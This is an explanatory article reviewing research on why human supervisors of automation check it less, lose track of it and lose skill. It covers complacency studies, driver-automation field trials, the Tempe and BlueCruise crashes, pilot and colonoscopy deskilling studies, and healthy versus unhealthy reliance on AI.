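Suppose a machine gets 5% of its outputs wrong and its supervisor checks one output in five. In 100 outputs, the supervisor will find one error on average and miss four. Anyone who counts the unchecked outputs as correct will think the machine is 99% reliable instead of 95%. If they then check only one output in 20, they will find one error in 400 outputs on average, and the machine will seem 99.75% reliable. A supervisor could avoid this mistake by keeping a tally of only the outputs they check, which would still show about one error in 20, but few people do.

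In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey included trust in a broader model of complacency and automation bias. The model starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to pay too little attention to an automated system. This tendency depends on the person's attitudes to technology, and on how much the system does and how reliably and consistently it does it. Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation, especially on how much other work the person has. If it does, the person looks at less of the relevant information, or looks without taking it in, and begins to lose track of what the machine is doing. This does no harm until the machine is wrong, when the person fails to act or follows bad advice.

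The model also has two feedback loops. Each uneventful period with the machine increases complacency potential, while a failure that the person notices lowers their trust and makes them more careful. With a very reliable machine, the first loop operates almost all the time and the second hardly ever.

The evidence that trust itself makes people check less is weak. In an eye-tracking experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson found no relation between how much people trusted the automated monitor and how they monitored it. But with 24 participants, they could have missed a moderate correlation, because only one of about 0.4 or more would stand out from chance. Bailey and Scerbo found that people with more trust monitored less well, but only when they pooled their data.

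Pooling data from people who use different systems can by itself produce a correlation between trust and poor monitoring. If one group works with a reliable system and another with an unreliable one, the first will probably trust its system more and check it less. The correlation will then appear across the two groups even if the most trusting people in each group check as often as the most suspicious. The system's reliability may be affecting trust and checking separately.

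The drone experiment by Gouraud and colleagues points the same way, since the more reliable autopilot raised trust but not, detectably, mind wandering.

### Measuring complacency potential

If some people tend to monitor any machine too little, an employer might be able to identify them with a questionnaire. Most of the questions in the usual one, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, are about whether people think particular machines are reliable. Its designers tested it on 139 people and concluded that it measured confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Many later researchers have added up the answers into a single score.

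Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave 475 online workers the 12 questionnaire items they could obtain. Neither the questionnaire's four-part division nor a single total score fitted the answers well. This casts some doubt on studies that divided people into high and low scorers, including the one by Prinzel and colleagues.

Merritt and colleagues also wrote ten new items. Many of them ask people to imagine being busy, because nearly everyone would say they'd watch a machine if they had nothing else to do. The answers formed two scales. One measures willingness to hand work to automation. The other measures whether people think a running machine is worth watching, with items such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

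People who like to delegate to machines were only slightly more likely to think monitoring is unnecessary (the two scales had a correlation of 0.14). A general tendency to trust machines correlated much more strongly with liking to delegate (0.56) than with attitudes to monitoring (0.16).

The researchers then asked people how often they would check on the automation in situations such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. Attitudes to monitoring accounted for about 14% of the variation in the answers. Expecting automation to be nearly perfect accounted for about 6%, a general tendency to trust machines for about 2%, and the older complacency scale for less than 1%.

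The 14% is not very impressive, since people who call monitoring a waste of time will naturally predict that they would do little of it, and nobody observed what they did. The low figure for trust is more informative. Merritt and colleagues point out that other work can draw a person's attention away even from a machine they do not trust. But they measured trust in machines in general, and trust in the machine someone works with every day might matter more.

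### Learned carelessness

In the 1990s the German psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt described what they called learned carelessness, which does not require trust in the machine. Skipping a check saves effort immediately, and nearly every time nothing bad happens. The person is therefore rewarded for skipping and hardly ever punished, so they skip more, even if they would still say the machine might fail. Parasuraman and Manzey compare the first feedback loop in their model to this process.

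Suppose a skipped check leads to visible harm once in 1,000 times, and each of 100 workers skips ten checks a day. After 20 working days, about 82 of them will have skipped 200 checks without visible harm. They will be right that skipping a check is usually harmless, but they won't have learned how bad the rare harm would be.

Driving is a good setting for studying this process because many drivers now supervise a car that steers itself. In 1999 Dick de Waard and colleagues tested an automated highway in a driving simulator. When the automation failed in an emergency, only half of the drivers took over. Learned carelessness would produce this result, but so would trust or surprise. A single failure at the end of a drive also cannot show whether drivers had become less careful along the way, so researchers have to follow the same drivers over time to find out.

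### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, worked with researchers at MIT to lend people cars with partial automation. This technology controls the steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

In the first trial, ten people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) treated handling electronic devices and taking both hands off the wheel as signs of disengagement. At the start, drivers did these things about as often with automation as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to do them when using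 Pilot Assist as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Drivers using adaptive cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the original ten drivers as group A and added two more groups. Trained analysts watched video of highway driving and recorded when drivers used a phone, pressed the car's controls, ate, groomed or read. The table gives the share of driving time spent on these activities and the hours of Pilot Assist driving the figures are based on.

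| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Distraction in groups A and B changed as learned carelessness predicts. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, as if they were monitoring it, but in the second half of the month they were more distracted.

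However, the evidence for this increase is thin. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% represents roughly nine minutes of distraction, in about 25 episodes. A few long distractions, such as eating a meal, could have produced the increase. The increase in group A was not statistically significant, and those drivers also became more distracted when driving manually, so some of the change may have come from getting used to a borrowed car with cameras in it.

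Group C provided far more data and showed almost no increase in distraction. Its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. Unlike the other drivers, they had newer software in their cars, and the researchers had recruited them for their high highway mileage and emphasised the benefits of the automation when training them.

These drivers may also have learned faster because they used the system more. On average, each driver in group C had two hours of recorded Pilot Assist driving in the first two weeks, while each driver in groups A and B had about 15 minutes in the whole month. If carelessness grows with hours of use rather than with weeks, group C could have gone through the same change in the first few days, and a two-week average would hide it. The researchers could test this by plotting distraction against hours of use.

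Growing trust could explain the pattern in groups A and B as well as learned carelessness can. Drivers used the automation slightly less in the second half of the month, which is weak evidence against growing trust, because drivers who trusted it more might be expected to use it more. But they may have used it less because it was no longer new to them.

A second trial gives clearer evidence that drivers learn from consequences. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who spent a month with a Tesla whose Autopilot reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, as drivers learned how long they could ignore the reminders before the car did anything unpleasant.

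### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the car, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash.

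The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator, and had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

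The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It ruled out the operator's fatigue, intoxication and inexperience as factors. The probable cause, it found, was her failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency.

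Trust seems an incomplete explanation, because the system was experimental and Uber had put the operator there expecting it to fail sometimes. Learned carelessness fits better. If she had looked at her phone on earlier trips, the car would usually have driven safely anyway, and Uber, whose oversight was poor, was unlikely to correct her. But the investigators did not measure how much she trusted the car. Phones are also tempting in themselves, and people look at them in cars with no automation.

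The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but the distraction is also the main evidence for the complacency.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

In two crashes in early 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash, and three people in the other cars died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation.

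In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked away from the road at the car's infotainment screen. Moments before the crash, the driver ahead, who probably had a better view, saw the same obstacle in time and changed lanes to avoid it.

The Philadelphia crash is harder to interpret. According to the NTSB, the driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, and she was probably distracted by her phone. She was also driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Any of these could have caused a crash without automation.

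The crashes show a weakness in learning from experience. A driver may use BlueCruise for months in moving traffic and rarely, if ever, come up behind a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The NTSB judged that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle this situation. The driver would therefore have learned from months of uneventful driving that looking away was safe, without having experienced the situation in which it was most dangerous.

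### Social loafing

People often make less effort in a group than they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others clapped or pulled with them. Social loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. If people treat a machine as a partner, someone who double-checks a good machine's output is in much the same position.

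An early test by Onnasch and Panayotidis in 2020 was inconclusive. They asked people to fill gift bags with cotton balls alone, with another person, or with a robot. Participants filled as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as without one, but those working with the robot tended to say they had made the least effort.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) gave 42 students a more demanding task, searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some students worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot arm appeared to have inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The experimenters had staged the inspection and placed the marks themselves. They marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, but left five of the 24 in the last quarter unmarked.

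The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long they spent on it. On both measures, students with the robot worked as hard as those without it. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. They also rated their own effort and sense of responsibility similarly.

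Yet the students with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects that it missed, while those working alone found 4.23. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They compare this with an earlier study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong. People in complacency experiments also missed malfunctions on gauges directly in their line of sight.

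The evidence for this result is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference is also based on only five defects per person.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. Before the robot's first miss, students working with it had seen 240 pictures with no unmarked defects, while those working alone had searched for 72 defects. People report fewer targets when targets are rare, even if they have no partner. To separate loafing from this effect, an experimenter would need a third group who worked alone on boards with hardly any defects.

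The second inspection was worthwhile even though the students lost some attention. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed about 19. The robot missed five, and the students who checked after it found most of those, leaving fewer than two. If they had been as attentive as the students working alone, less than one would have remained.

### Seeing a partner's results

Cymek also studied whether it matters that the second inspector can see the first one's findings. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E. Some worked alone, and the others believed they were the first or second member of a pair whose other member was a person, not a machine.

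In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, neither partner saw the other's marks. People in pairs searched as much of each image as people working alone, spent as long on it and found at least as many targets. Two partners together found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together find about 65%, so there was no sign that sharing the job had reduced anyone's effort.

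The second experiment involved 57 people and was nonblinded. The second inspectors saw marks they thought came from their partner, but the experimenters had scripted them. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and after that the supposed partner missed everything.

| Role in the nonblinded experiment | Seconds per image | False alarms in the session | Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 |
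|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.62 | 1.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 8.89 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector | 7.02 | 0.42 | 3.05 |

The second inspectors spent clearly less time on each image than the first inspectors. But social loafing means making less effort than one would alone, and the second inspectors differed from people working alone by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gap between the first and second inspectors seems to have arisen because the first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, worked harder than usual. The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, which suggests they had become more reluctant to add marks of their own.

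Earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey produced a larger effect. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked far less than people working alone, but those who did not see the ratings checked as much as those working alone. Cymek suggests that the extra workload made people more willing to save effort on the shared task.

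Those second inspectors did not put the effort they saved into the other task for which they alone were responsible. They seem to have put in less effort overall, which counts against the view that people check less only because other work needs their attention.

Adding a second human supervisor may do little to make up for the first one's inattention. In one experiment that Cymek describes, two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time. Each checked it so much less than a person working alone that together they did not verify significantly more of its decisions than one person did.

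### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations overlap because a reliable machine gives people reasons to trust it, lets them skip checks without consequences, and makes their own contribution seem unnecessary. They differ in what, besides the machine's reliability, should change a person's effort.

| Explanation | Effort should fall when | Effort should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | People believe the machine is reliable, from experience or from what they have heard | They see it fail or learn where it is weak |
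| Learned carelessness | They have skipped many checks without harm, whatever they believe | Skipping a check has a prompt cost |
| Social loafing | Their work duplicates a partner's and nobody can tell who did what | Others can see what each person contributed |

One experiment on human inspectors tested whether trust in a partner's reputation is enough to make people relax. Some second inspectors were told that their partner was highly experienced, but this made no difference to how many flaws they found. However, the partner caught only 66% of the flaws, and the second inspectors could see this, so the experiment shows mainly that a partner's observed performance matters more than their reputation.

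Nobody eased off in the blinded inspections, even though the conditions were standard for social loafing. Partners were duplicating each other's work and had been told that only their combined result would count. In the chemical task, effort fell only when people could see a partner's good results. This suggests that seeing someone else do the job well matters more than knowing they are doing it, which is closer to trust or learned carelessness than to social loafing. However, inspectors whose marks were passed on put in extra effort, which fits social loafing if the difference was not due to chance.

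The best evidence for learned carelessness comes from the drivers who discovered how long they could ignore a warning. Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment supports it less, because people's monitoring of a constantly reliable system worsened for half an hour and then improved. If carelessness grows when it goes unpunished, their monitoring should have kept getting worse. Perhaps the participants knew that the system missed some malfunctions and were still working out how to divide their time, whereas drivers on an ordinary road have little reason to correct themselves.

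A single experiment could test all three explanations by showing every inspector the same marks on the same boards. Researchers could tell some inspectors that the marks come from a colleague and others that they come from a simple tool, to see whether people need a partner to loaf. To test learned carelessness, they could charge some inspectors a small penalty immediately after each missed defect. If those inspectors' checking improved while their ratings of the machine's reliability stayed the same, trust could not be the reason.

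## Losing track of the situation and losing the skill

A supervisor who stops watching closely does no harm until the machine fails and they have to act. By then they may have lost track of the process, which can happen within minutes, and need time to work out what is going on. If they have left the work to the machine for months or years, they may also have forgotten how to do it. Someone who has only lost track can catch up by studying the displays, but nobody can relearn a skill during an emergency.

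### Falling out of the loop

A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the system is doing and are slow or unable to take over. They lack situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. The second officer of the Royal Majesty heard his lookouts report blue and white water ahead, but he apparently did not understand that this meant shallow water, and so did not foresee the grounding.

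A supervisor has to keep track of the automation as well as the process it controls. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example of pilots losing track of the automation. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as they intended.

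*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested whether automation makes people lose track of the situation. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules to a problem. The program's share of the decisions ranged from none to all. The program then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

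Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure, and people's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who receives a finished route can accept it without the understanding needed to work it out.

Unlike the 1993 complacency experiments, this experiment gave people only one task, navigation, so other work could not draw their attention away. They also did not have months to forget a skill. The experiment is therefore evidence of a separate problem that develops faster than skill loss and comes from not doing the thinking oneself. It is weaker evidence that low awareness caused the slow decisions, because passivity could have caused both.

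### More automation, harder falls

If passivity is the problem, it should get worse as the machine does more. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages of work that a machine can take over. A hospital system, for example, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an automatic pump. The degree of automation is higher if the machine covers later stages or does more within a stage.

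The experiments measured such different things that the researchers compared only rankings. For each experiment, they calculated a correlation that is +1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The table shows the averages.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
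| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the machine fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported, but it is less certain that more automation makes people do worse when it fails. Of the nine experiments that tested this, five found that people did worse after more automation, three found practically no relation, and one found that they did better. The average effect was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.03), and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. For situation awareness, the two-sided value would be about 0.10.

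The harm seemed much greater when the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. In experiments where it did, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers behind the meta-analysis therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a failure would be serious. But only two of the six experiments in this group appear to have tested manual performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin laboratory where two of those researchers worked. The problem could plausibly start when the machine begins choosing, since people who choose an action have to understand the situation, but two experiments are little evidence for a design rule.

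One of the exceptions was Endsley's own study with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compared several ways of dividing a control task between person and computer. In the meta-analysis's ranking of the study's results, more automation went with better situation awareness and higher reported workload, but had almost no relation to performance after a failure.

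Some engineers doubt that such experiments can guide the design of complex systems. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a simple task will not predict how operators of a power station, for example, will perform. They would rather base design principles on observations in complex settings. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in a realistic simulation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off, which he helped to formulate, and argues that refining the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

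### Bainbridge's argument

Lost awareness and lost skill are both part of an argument Bainbridge (1983) made in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly about industrial process plants. It starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone who can.

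Taking over from automation requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge says this skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring the automation may handle the plant like a novice. They will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

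The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor facing a sudden failure doesn't have that time. For example, the operator in the Tempe crash looked up only about a second before the collision.

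People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but the operator Bainbridge describes will probably be less skilled and have more to do as a result.

Operators also can't be relied on to watch for trouble. Citing Mackworth's research, Bainbridge writes that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging whether a decision is right. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

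Some of these premises are too strong. Detection declined in Mackworth's experiments but did not collapse, so watching for rare events is difficult, not impossible. People can also check some decisions they could not have made as well themselves. A dispatcher may be unable to plan the shortest route through a hundred addresses, but can easily see that a computer's route leaves out an address.

Bainbridge also recognized that some operators resist relying on the machine. She knew of a plant where they switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, who are otherwise left with a job that is "very boring but very responsible".

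### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge's claim that skills fade without use is the easiest to test, because researchers can take the automation away. Casner, Geven and colleagues did this in a simulator with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

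In a 1971 study, people learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and work the controls, but became much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults. Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying, and can practise by hand now and then or follow in their heads what the automation is doing.

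The 747 pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills, although only two of the 16 ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. On the way down to the airport, they strayed from their assigned course, speed or altitude about as often when flying by hand as in other conditions, allowing for chance. They had more trouble breaking off the landing and climbing away. Without the flight director, they were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

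The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to find their way using radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and none of them had practised this recently. All but one could still tune the equipment, but four never set the final course for landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach. Only one pilot made no such errors.

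The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly turning off the system that reports failures. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was. When the altimeter was faulty, five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

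About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flies get less mental practice, and so lose more skill.

This is the most direct evidence that disengagement leads to dependence, but it has large gaps. Nobody tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and there was no comparison group from older aircraft, so the loss of skill is an inference. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between mind wandering and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers measured mind wandering on the day of the test, not over the preceding years, so the pilots whose minds wandered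 may have made mistakes because they were distracted that day.

Other researchers have found more damage to hand-eye skills. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. How far the pilots strayed from the correct path varied with their rank (captain or first officer) and the aircraft they flew (short-haul or long-haul), and these groups differ in how much they practise. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying was below the standard for an airline transport pilot.

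These results are compatible with Casner's because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots followed the path. A pilot can lose precision and still stay within wide limits. Bainbridge expected this loss of precision.

The skill Casner's pilots had most clearly lost was keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. Supervisors need this skill to follow what the automation is doing, so those who lose it will find supervision harder even when they are paying attention.

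### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In medicine, researchers can compare the same doctors before and after they start using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

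The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed too. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 of the examinations studied in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but the researchers had no record of how long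 doctors spent looking.

The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period are also a reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the work had changed. Such a change would explain at least part of the drop in detection without AI.

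The detection rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. At the centre with the highest initial rate, it fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, though Budzyń and colleagues note that unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. At the other three centres combined, it fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten their skills. They had decades of experience and were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. They may have got used to waiting for a marker to appear. In an experiment the researchers cite, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. That habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

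*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' detection rates without AI over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study compared 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined without AI. In those examinations, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

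Three years is a better test than three months, but this study covered a single hospital, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), points out that the research team included developers of the AI. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the Japanese doctors might have improved more without it, and the Polish doctors might have got worse anyway.

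*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Replying to letters about that study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori themselves called it "hypothesis-generating". They are right to be cautious, because the evidence does not yet show that AI makes experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas.

### Skills that people never acquire

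Beginners who rely on automation may fail to gain a skill in the first place. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learned an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a later quiz taken without AI, that half averaged 50% and the other half averaged 67%. The programmers with the assistant had not finished the programming tasks significantly faster.

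The experiment assigned programmers to use the AI at random, so it is better evidence of cause than the studies of pilots and doctors. It also supports Bainbridge's premise that people learn how a system behaves by working with it themselves. Among the programmers who used the AI, those who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write all the code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it does not show whether the programmers would have caught up with more experience.

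The result matters for supervision because reviewing code takes much of the same knowledge as writing it. An experienced programmer who moves to reviewing an AI's work already has that knowledge, like the former manual operators in the plants Bainbridge described. But someone who starts their career as a reviewer may never acquire it.

### A circle of reliance

Many writers describe these problems as a circle in which people working beside a reliable machine do less, lose skill, rely on the machine more, and then lose still more skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to people who oversee AI agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add a possible second loop, in which developers train new models on the approvals of people who have stopped looking closely. Theirs is a position paper that argues from other people's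 research, and the strength of the evidence varies between links in the circle.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People check a reliable machine less | Experiments on complacency and shared inspection | Measured, mostly in laboratories |
| People who do less are slower or worse at taking over | Endsley and Kiris; nine experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis | Measured, with mixed results |
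| People who leave the work to the machine lose skill, or never gain it | Casner and colleagues; Budzyń and colleagues; Okumura and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin | Measured for beginners; inferred for pilots; disputed for doctors |
| People who have lost skill rely on the machine more | None of these studies | Assumed |

Losing skill could plausibly lead people to rely more on automation. Someone who can no longer do a job well misses more errors when checking the machine's work, so leaving more of the job to the machine may be sensible for them, even though the arrangement as a whole has become less safe. But people can also respond to a loss of skill by practising, as pilots do when they turn off the autopilot to maintain their flying skills.

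Even if every link holds, the circle need not continue until no skill is left. Suppose that losing one point of skill leads a person to hand over enough extra work to lose another half point, which then costs them a quarter point, and so on. They will lose two points in all. If each lost point costs them a further 0.9, the total will be ten. In general, if each point costs a further g points, and g is less than 1, the total for every point first lost is

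total loss = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 1 or more, the loss will continue until something else stops it. None of these studies estimated g, so they cannot show whether the circle is a minor or a serious problem. To estimate it, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, regularly testing their unaided skill and recording how much they leave to the machine.

### When dependence is unhealthy

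Depending on a machine is not in itself a problem. Few people mind being unable to make their own clothes. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened in the Polish study as "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who no longer must search every frame for adenomas can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this reallocation becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

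Reliance is unhealthy if the person would not endorse it on reflection, or if it removes a capacity that they or others still need. Unhealthy reliance differs from overreliance, which depends on how reliable the machine is and what is at stake. A student who has a flawless AI write every essay is not overrelying on it to produce good essays, but the reliance is unhealthy if the student wanted to learn to write.

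AI developers draw similar lines in their guidelines for model behavior. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may just want the code, but Claude should treat them differently if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Under a rule that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in October 2025, its models should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which protects people's relationships more than their skills.

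A person's endorsement of their reliance on automation is not enough when others bear the risk. A pilot might be content to lose the ability to navigate without a computer, but the passengers still need someone on board who has it. People may also endorse their reliance because they do not know what they have lost. The pilots Casner studied would have had little chance on ordinary flights to find out how they would handle a faulty airspeed reading.

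Relying on a calculator is healthy for most adults. An accountant who has forgotten long division will probably not miss it, and can easily find another calculator if one breaks. The accountant still needs a rough sense of the right answer, because a calculator doesn't detect an extra zero typed by mistake. For a child learning arithmetic, the same reliance could be unhealthy if it replaced practice that later mathematics requires.

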